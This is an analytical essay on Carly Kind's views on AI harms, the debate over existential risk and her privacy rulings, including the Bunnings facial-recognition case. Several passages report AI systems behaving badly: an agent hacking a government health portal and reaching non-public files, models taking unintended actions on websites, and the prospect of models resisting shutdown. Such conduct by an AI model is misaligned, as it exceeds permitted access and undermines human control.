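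On 17 May 2024, about three months after Kind left, her former colleagues argued in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) that the new body couldn't yet provide proper assurance that AI systems were safe. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* attributes the critique to Davies, Strait and Birtwistle. They had spoken to dozens of experts on evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do. Developers can game these tests by training a model on the test questions. A small change to a product can also make its behaviour unpredictable, so a result for one version may reveal little about the next. Most importantly, they argued, safety depends on where and how people use a system, which a laboratory test of the underlying model can't capture.

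Access was another problem. Companies had promised to let the institute test models before release, but according to press reports three of the four major developers had not done so for their latest models. Davies, Strait and Birtwistle proposed that:

- the institute work with the regulators of particular sectors to test products in the settings where people would use them;
- Parliament give it legal powers to obtain models, training data and documentation;
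- the institute and other regulators be able to block a release or take an unsafe product off the market.

They compared this with the regulation of medicines. They suggested that fees on industry might help cover the cost of such regulatory systems, which is usually more than £100 million a year.

The power to block releases would help with both kinds of risk, but testing in context mostly addresses present-day harms. A hospital trial could show whether a chatbot misleads doctors, but probably not whether the model would resist being shut down.

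### Does existential risk distract from present-day harms?

The distraction claim depends on scarcity. Newspaper space, funders' money and parliamentary time are limited, so using them on extinction risk may leave less for discrimination. Davies called parliamentary time "a scarce resource" in July 2023, though he was asking for legislation that would help with both.

Brauner and Chan, who helped collect signatures for the extinction statement, replied that the two problems have common causes. Developers don't know how to make AI behave exactly as they intend, and competition pushes companies and governments to deploy it without enough checks. They cited the Dutch tax authority, which used AI risk profiles, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty. They feared that the same pressures would lead people to give much more capable systems control of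 economic and military power. They proposed independent audits, public oversight of computing power and human control over critical decisions.

This is a good argument that one set of rules could reduce both risks, but it doesn't show that governments will adopt those rules. A government could pay for tests of whether models help people make bioweapons and do nothing about its own tax office.

Events after the spring of 2023 are evidence against the idea that talk of existential risk greatly distracted from present-day harms, at least in the United States. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights. On 1 November ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on current harms. Google searches for leading critics of present-day AI, and for organisations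 including the Ada Lovelace Institute, mostly held steady or rose. Swoboda and colleagues add that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

This evidence is still weak, because nobody knows what would have happened without the talk of extinction. ChatGPT had made people more interested in AI, so without that talk current harms might have received even more attention and money.

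Britain is a harder test, because its government did give priority to frontier AI. It gave the taskforce £100 million while, according to Davies, regulators lacked the money and powers to deal with ordinary harms. It was also pursuing a data protection bill that would weaken limits on fully automated decisions about people. But ministers had set out their light-touch approach to AI in July 2022, before ChatGPT, so the extinction statement can't have caused it. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British policy, notes that the government also refrained from regulating frontier development, and that the government elected in 2024 promised to fill this gap but had not yet done so. Concern about existential risk may well have diverted some money and ministers' attention, but the lack of regulation had other causes.

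### Experiments on public opinion

The best experimental evidence concerns what ordinary people worry about. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential risk. Others saw five about immediate harms or five about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

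Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The same headlines mostly didn't lower ratings of immediate harms, which they should have done if the distraction claim were true of public opinion.

| Rating of immediate harms | Effect in the first or second experiment | Effect in the third experiment |
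|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they adjusted for this, only the rise of 0.18 was clearly significant. The fall of 0.42 in perceived impact fits the distraction claim and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, but it didn't reappear in the larger third experiment. In every group of that experiment, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

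These results can't show what happens to budgets or laws. A participant can rate both risks nine out of ten, but a minister with time for only one bill has to choose. Officials and funders may also spend months with advocates of one cause, whereas the participants read a few headlines. The public could stay worried about bias while a government moved its money elsewhere, or the reverse.

### How broad should "AI safety" be?

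Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue on philosophical grounds for a broad definition based on preventing harm, much like the one Davies and Birtwistle wanted. They ask which meaning of the term would be most useful, both for explaining what the field's typical projects have in common and for helping to reduce harm.

Defining the field by catastrophe does badly on the second test if it leads governments to ignore experts who could prevent other harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also reject the idea that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, because that would exclude proposals to license powerful models and philosophical work on AI's goals. They want researchers who study social harms to work more closely with those who study catastrophic harms, and politicians to hear from both groups. *AI Safety for Everyone* supports their position with a literature review that found much safety research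 on current systems, including work to make them harder to manipulate and easier to understand.

A broad definition includes more people but doesn't settle how to divide the money. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would judge each project on its merits, which means comparing a well-documented harm with an uncertain catastrophe. People who disagree about the chance of extinction will still disagree about that comparison.

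Their definition is also narrower than the institute's in one respect. They think questions about power and legitimacy are mostly not about reducing harm, so they place much of that work outside AI safety. Davies and Birtwistle counted unequal power as a structural harm. Kind's question about whether a system should exist at all might therefore count as AI safety under the institute's definition but not always under the narrower one.

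### Birtwistle's premise in 2026

Birtwistle's remark about capabilities that models didn't yet have was reasonable in 2023, but it is now out of date for some of the risks on the summit's agenda.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during testing and internal use.

In December the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, reported that recent models could break into its hardest simulated company network, though nobody was defending it. Bengio's warning at Chatham House about cybersecurity has held up well.

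Governments can no longer set frontier risks aside on the grounds that the models don't exist. Davies and Birtwistle's objection that a focus on extreme risks would leave out all existing systems is also weaker, because some existing systems now have dangerous capabilities. But skill at hacking doesn't show that a model would try to take control, so it isn't evidence that extinction is near.

Birtwistle's main recommendation, that governments regulate AI without waiting for better evidence, doesn't depend on his premise, and there are now more reasons to follow it. The institute's 2024 proposals relied heavily on the power to block a release, which does nothing about a model that its developer is still testing. The reporting duties that Davies proposed in July 2023 come closer to covering such models, because they would apply during development and testing.

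## Privacy Commissioner from 2024: acting on harms that AI already causes

On 6 May 2024, the Sydney Morning Herald published Kind's first sit-down interview as Privacy Commissioner. Ilanbey (2024), in *Privacy Commissioner Urges Caution on AI Rollout*, reported that she was "not terrified of an AI-future" but was concerned about how quickly people were deploying AI. "I'm frustrated there's a sense of urgency for deployment," Kind said. She thought the fear of missing out on AI was leaving people too little time to work out what good use would look like and how existing laws applied.

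The words "not terrified" are the reporter's, and the article doesn't include the question that prompted them. Kind may have been talking about extinction, lost jobs or AI in general. Someone can also think a disaster is possible and worth preventing without being terrified of it. Her complaint about urgency is clearer and much the same as her "permanent beta" objection to Microsoft a year earlier, though she now had legal powers.

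### Precaution and power

On the day the interview appeared, Kind (2024) told the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) in Sydney that "you can't go wrong with a precautionary approach" when colleagues are eager to try experimental AI tools. She recommended privacy impact assessments, in which an organisation works out how a project could affect people's privacy. This precaution is much milder than the pause letter's, since it may slow down one product in one organisation. Privacy law does little about the risks of AI tools that use no personal information, but Kind said these risks can still be substantial, particularly the risk of error.

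She illustrated the difficulty with her work for the UN Refugee Agency in West Africa. Staff there felt that data protection came second to protecting refugees, and citing rules and standards did not persuade them. They changed their practices only when she explained that data protection would help them protect refugees. If the agency shared its biometric registries, for example, a government might use them to identify people who had fled persecution.

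The next day, in Brisbane, Kind (2024) said that privacy "at its core" is about power. She said generative AI was disrupting some industries where power had been centralised, but that powerful institutions could also use AI to gain more power. In Sydney she had pointed out that a few technology companies control much of the computing power, data and expertise behind AI. She worried about people losing control to companies and governments. People who fear existential risk share that worry, but they also worry about losing control to the AI systems themselves.

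By September 2024 she was suspicious of claims about AI's promise. She told Cropp that the people vouching for the technology's feasibility also had "a vested interest" in support for it. She was talking about AI as a source of innovation and growth, so the remark doesn't show that she thinks companies invented the risk of extinction. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so hype is now a weaker reason for doubt, although the companies still have a vested interest.

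### Choosing cases that change markets

Kind took over a regulator that rarely went to court. She could seek penalties only for serious or repeated breaches of privacy, and according to Ilanbey the office had begun just two such cases in nine years. In *Privacy Commissioner indicates imminent changes to enforcement focus in Australia*, Fraser, Clift and colleagues describe her Sydney speech as the start of a move to "outcome-based enforcement". She told Cropp that she wanted to bring cases where "our intervention is actually going to reshape products", services and platforms. A well-chosen case could change what data a whole industry collects, not just get one complainant's data deleted.

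This strategy costs money. Kind said the law advances through test cases, but an office with a tight budget finds it hard to justify a case that has reasonable grounds but might fail. A tight budget therefore makes it harder to act on new dangers of any kind, because a regulator is least sure of winning the first case about a new technology.

Parliament made enforcement easier in 2024 by adding penalties for less serious breaches. In 2025 the Federal Court imposed the first civil penalties under the Privacy Act, against Australian Clinical Labs, in a case about poor data security rather than AI.

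### Training data and trust

In October 2024 the OAIC published two guides to AI, one for organisations that develop or train generative models and one for those that use commercial AI products. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes that neither is binding. Under the guide for developers, training a model on personal information that a company collected for another purpose is in most cases a secondary use, which the Privacy Act restricts. According to Capital Brief, Kind said at the time that the protections could still be stronger.

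Weeks earlier the OAIC had begun asking questions about I-MED, a radiology network. The news site Crikey had reported that I-MED collected patients' data without their consent to train AI models for the company Harrison.ai. The OAIC concluded that I-MED had removed identifying details well enough that the office did not need to go further. In August 2025 Kind published the inquiry as a case study of good governance, with a note that it was not an endorsement. In May 2026 she called the matter an investigation, but according to the note, the office never opened one and did not compel I-MED to produce documents.

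The Act protects information about identifiable people, so I-MED could comply by removing the details that identified its patients, even if they never agreed to help build a commercial product. The Act does little to address whether patients want a product built from de-identified data or who should profit from it, which are the kinds of questions Kind had raised in London.

In her blog post of 1 August 2025 (dated in MLex's *AI will only boost productivity if underpinned by trust*, 2025), Kind also responded to technology companies that had told an official inquiry that strict privacy enforcement might hold back productivity. She argued that AI would not deliver its economic benefits unless Australians trusted it. She cited a survey for the competition regulator in which 83 percent of people agreed that companies should ask for consent before training AI on their data.

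The survey shows that people want to be asked for consent, but it doesn't show that they will avoid AI if they aren't asked. Kind had told Cropp that people accept cookies and tick consent boxes because they feel they have no choice, not because they don't care. If that is right, people may also use AI products they distrust, and companies could become more productive without earning their trust. Her case for consent is stronger as an argument about rights than about economic growth.

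In the inquiry's interim report, the government's Productivity Commission proposed letting organisations defend themselves by showing that they had acted in the best interests of people's privacy. Kind objected that a doctor might then use an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and writes the notes, without telling the patient. The commission dropped the proposal in its final report in December 2025.

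### Facial recognition at Bunnings

Kind's best-known decision on AI concerns Bunnings, a large hardware chain. According to the OAIC, the company ran facial recognition through the security cameras of 63 stores (62 on a later OAIC page) in Victoria and New South Wales between November 2018 and November 2021. The system captured the face of everyone who came in, probably hundreds of thousands of people, and compared it with a database of people whom Bunnings considered high-risk.

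Australian law treats biometric information as sensitive, so an organisation generally needs consent to collect it. There are exceptions, called "permitted general situations". MinterEllison's *Bunnings under the hammer for facial recognition breach* describes the two that Bunnings relied on:

- the company reasonably believed that it had to collect the information to prevent a serious threat to safety, and asking for consent was unreasonable or impractical;
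- the company suspected serious misconduct or unlawful activity, and reasonably believed that facial recognition was necessary to take appropriate action.

Kind rejected both in her determination of 19 November 2024. She found that the system had collected sensitive information even if it held a face for only milliseconds. In a blog post that day, she wrote that a retailer deciding whether facial recognition is necessary should ask how well the technology would achieve its aim, whether something less intrusive would do the same job, and whether the benefits outweigh the loss of privacy.

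In her view, Bunnings failed on each point. The system was designed to recognise repeat offenders, who were only a small part of the stores' security problem, and an offender could defeat this kind of technology with a mask. The system was also "the most intrusive option", because it affected every customer, not just the dangerous ones. Most customers didn't know about it. Kind ordered Bunnings not to repeat the conduct and to publish a statement about it. According to Digital Policy Alert, she also ordered the company to destroy any of the information it still held after a year.

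Bunnings (2024) announced the same day that it would seek a review, saying it had balanced privacy against the need to protect staff and customers. Klimt, Brown and Suzuki (2026) report in *Bunnings "wins" appeal on Facial Recognition Technology* that on 4 February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal, which can reconsider the merits of a regulator's decision, agreed with the company on the main point.

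| Question | Kind, 2024 | Tribunal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Act apply if the system keeps a face for milliseconds? | Yes | Yes |
| Could Bunnings scan customers without their consent? | No | Yes, to fight serious crime and protect people in its stores |
| Did Bunnings notify customers properly? | No | No |
| Did Bunnings have proper procedures for using the system? | No | No |

The tribunal accepted that the intrusion was significant. But Bunnings had a serious problem with violent repeat offenders, its stores were large, and customers could pick up an axe or a drill from the shelves. The company had also limited how much data it kept and secured that data. Bird & Bird's *Facial recognition and the Privacy Act* explains that a company needs a reasonable belief, backed by evidence, that collecting the information is necessary, but doesn't have to prove that facial recognition was its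 only option. According to the OAIC, the tribunal also found that Bunnings should have completed a "formal, structured and documented" risk assessment.

Kind did not appeal. In an OAIC statement, she said the decision confirmed a high bar for facial recognition and that retailers should treat it as a case study, not "a green light". Vladimirova, in *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all*, feared that the decision would lead to widespread use of the technology in shops. The tribunal's reasoning gives some support to Kind's reading, because Bunnings sells goods such as axes that a clothes shop doesn't. But plenty of retailers have trouble with repeat offenders, and a test based on what a company reasonably believes gives them room to argue for using facial recognition. Kind also has a reason to read the decision narrowly, since she has to persuade retailers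 to be careful.

### Did she ask whether Bunnings should use the system at all?

She did, though in a narrower form than in her 2020 essay. Suppose a system scans 300,000 shoppers and wrongly matches one in a thousand to a watchlist. It would flag 300 innocent people, and staff might throw them out or call the police. Better engineering could bring that number close to zero, but the system would still scan every customer's face. Kind's objection to indiscriminate scanning would therefore apply even to a perfectly accurate system, as her objection to police use of facial recognition did in 2020.

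But the Act let her consider only whether Bunnings could justify using this system in these stores for this purpose. In 2020 she had welcomed campaigns for moratoria and bans. As a regulator, she has said that the Act does not prohibit facial recognition in public spaces, according to the trade site Biometric Update.

The tribunal also considered whether Bunnings should have used the system, and reached the opposite conclusion. It counted technical safeguards in the company's favour and, under the legal test, gave weight to the company's own judgment, provided the company had evidence. Kind had argued at Chatham House that some decisions should not be left to companies, however well they behaved. Australian law leaves more of this decision to companies than she seems to have thought in 2024.

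### Action, agency and alternatives

Kind gave the keynote at the Sydney launch of Privacy Awareness Week on 4 May (Shao, 2026), three months after the tribunal's decision. She argued that Australians already knew privacy mattered, and organised her proposals under the words action, agency and alternatives (OAIC, 2026).

Kind wanted organisations to spend real money on compliance and handle complaints properly. Her office's 2026 survey found that 64 percent of Australians had been concerned in the past year about how an organisation handled their information. About half of them did not raise their concerns, most often because they thought it would make no difference. Only 9 percent of those who did complain said the organisation had resolved the matter to their satisfaction.

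She discussed AI under the theme of agency. She narrowed the subject to two present-day uses, training models on personal information and AI scribes in medical practices, because the term "has become so elastic it can obscure more than it reveals". She said she was interested in these uses "right now", which leaves open whether others might concern her later.

In the 2026 survey, 93 percent of people thought it was not fair and reasonable for organisations to train AI models and products on personal information. Kind compared this with the 83 percent in the competition regulator's earlier survey and said that concern had intensified. The figures can't show this, because the earlier survey asked instead whether companies should get consent. The 93 percent is still striking, but it measures disapproval of one practice, and Kind gave no figure for how far Australians trust AI companies. She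 said that some investigations into AI training were likely to lead to determinations or other action later in 2026.

Her other main example of lost agency was a determination, published about two weeks earlier, on 2Apply, a rental application website. Tenants who need a home can't easily refuse to answer a form's questions. Kind found that the form asked for too much and used wording that pressured people to answer. Its techniques included "confirmshaming", which makes people feel guilty for saying no, and "biased framing", which presents the benefits of sharing information but not the drawbacks. She treated these as breaches of the rule that organisations must collect information fairly. The case shows her concern with power more directly than Bunnings does, because a shopper can usually go elsewhere more easily than a tenant.

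Alternatives meant showing that online services could work differently. Kind's example was a draft Children's Online Privacy Code, under which services would collect only what they strictly needed, switch off optional collection by default, and delete a child's information on request. She argued, in what she called speculation, that companies might find the redesigned services better and that children might grow up to expect the same protections when they are adults. In September 2026 the government proposed a right to erasure and higher standards of consent as part of wider privacy reforms, according to So's *Federal government presents proposed updates to privacy laws* (2026). If parliament passes the reforms, adults may get some of these protections before anyone can test her hypothesis.

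### The duty to disclose automated decisions

From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must say in their privacy policies if they use a computer program to make, or materially inform, decisions that significantly affect people's rights or interests. The policy must list the kinds of decisions and the kinds of personal information involved (Neely, *Your privacy policy is now a penalty exposure*, 2026). The rule applies to simple software as well as AI. The OAIC published materials on the rule in September (*New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making*, 2026).

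A policy that leaves out required content can bring penalties of up to A$66,000, even if nobody has complained or suffered harm. The OAIC (2026) announced its first infringement and compliance notices under its new powers on 3 December.

Under the duty, a job applicant will learn that an employer uses software to sift applications, but not why the software rejected them. In May 2024 Kind also described a proposed right to ask for meaningful information about how such decisions are made, which would be more useful to someone who wants to challenge one. Disclosure helps journalists and campaigners find out which organisations use these systems. It would reveal almost nothing about whether a very capable model was dangerous, because it covers only the decisions a program makes about people, not its other abilities.

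### Extinction and the limits of her job

Kind's speeches of May 2024 and May 2026, her blog posts on Bunnings and productivity, and her interviews with the Sydney Morning Herald and MLex do not mention human extinction, superintelligence, frontier AI or Australia's AI Safety Institute. Nor do they discuss the pause letter, the extinction statement or the Bletchley Park summit. She has also spoken elsewhere, including on podcasts such as Mallesons' *Regulatory perspectives*. The programme for the IAPP's Sydney summit, *Opening General Session* (2026), listed her to speak about her role as a regulator on 3 December 2026, but no report of her remarks is known.

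In the MLex interview of 26 September 2024, she used the word "existential" to compare digital rights, not AI, with climate change. She told Cropp that digital rights "may not be as existential an issue" as climate change, but were "as systemic an issue as climate". She argued that individuals can't solve either problem alone. Declining cookies does little about the largest technology companies, just as giving up plastic straws does little about fossil fuel producers.

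Kind's silence on extinction is weak evidence of her opinion, because her office enforces privacy law. A commissioner could write nearly the same determination about a hardware shop whether she feared extinction or dismissed the risk.

Kind's silence on catastrophic risk is some evidence of her views, because she doesn't always keep to her brief. In May 2024 she talked about misogyny online and the concentration of power in technology companies, and joked that "when you're a hammer, everything looks like a nail". She could have mentioned catastrophic risk too, but she was listing problems that better privacy protection might reduce, and it is hard to see how privacy law would stop an AI system from resisting its developers.

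More capable AI could still bring the two subjects closer together. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that an OpenAI agent hacked Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal in June 2026 and accessed non-public files. A similar intrusion into patients' records would be a matter for the Privacy Commissioner.
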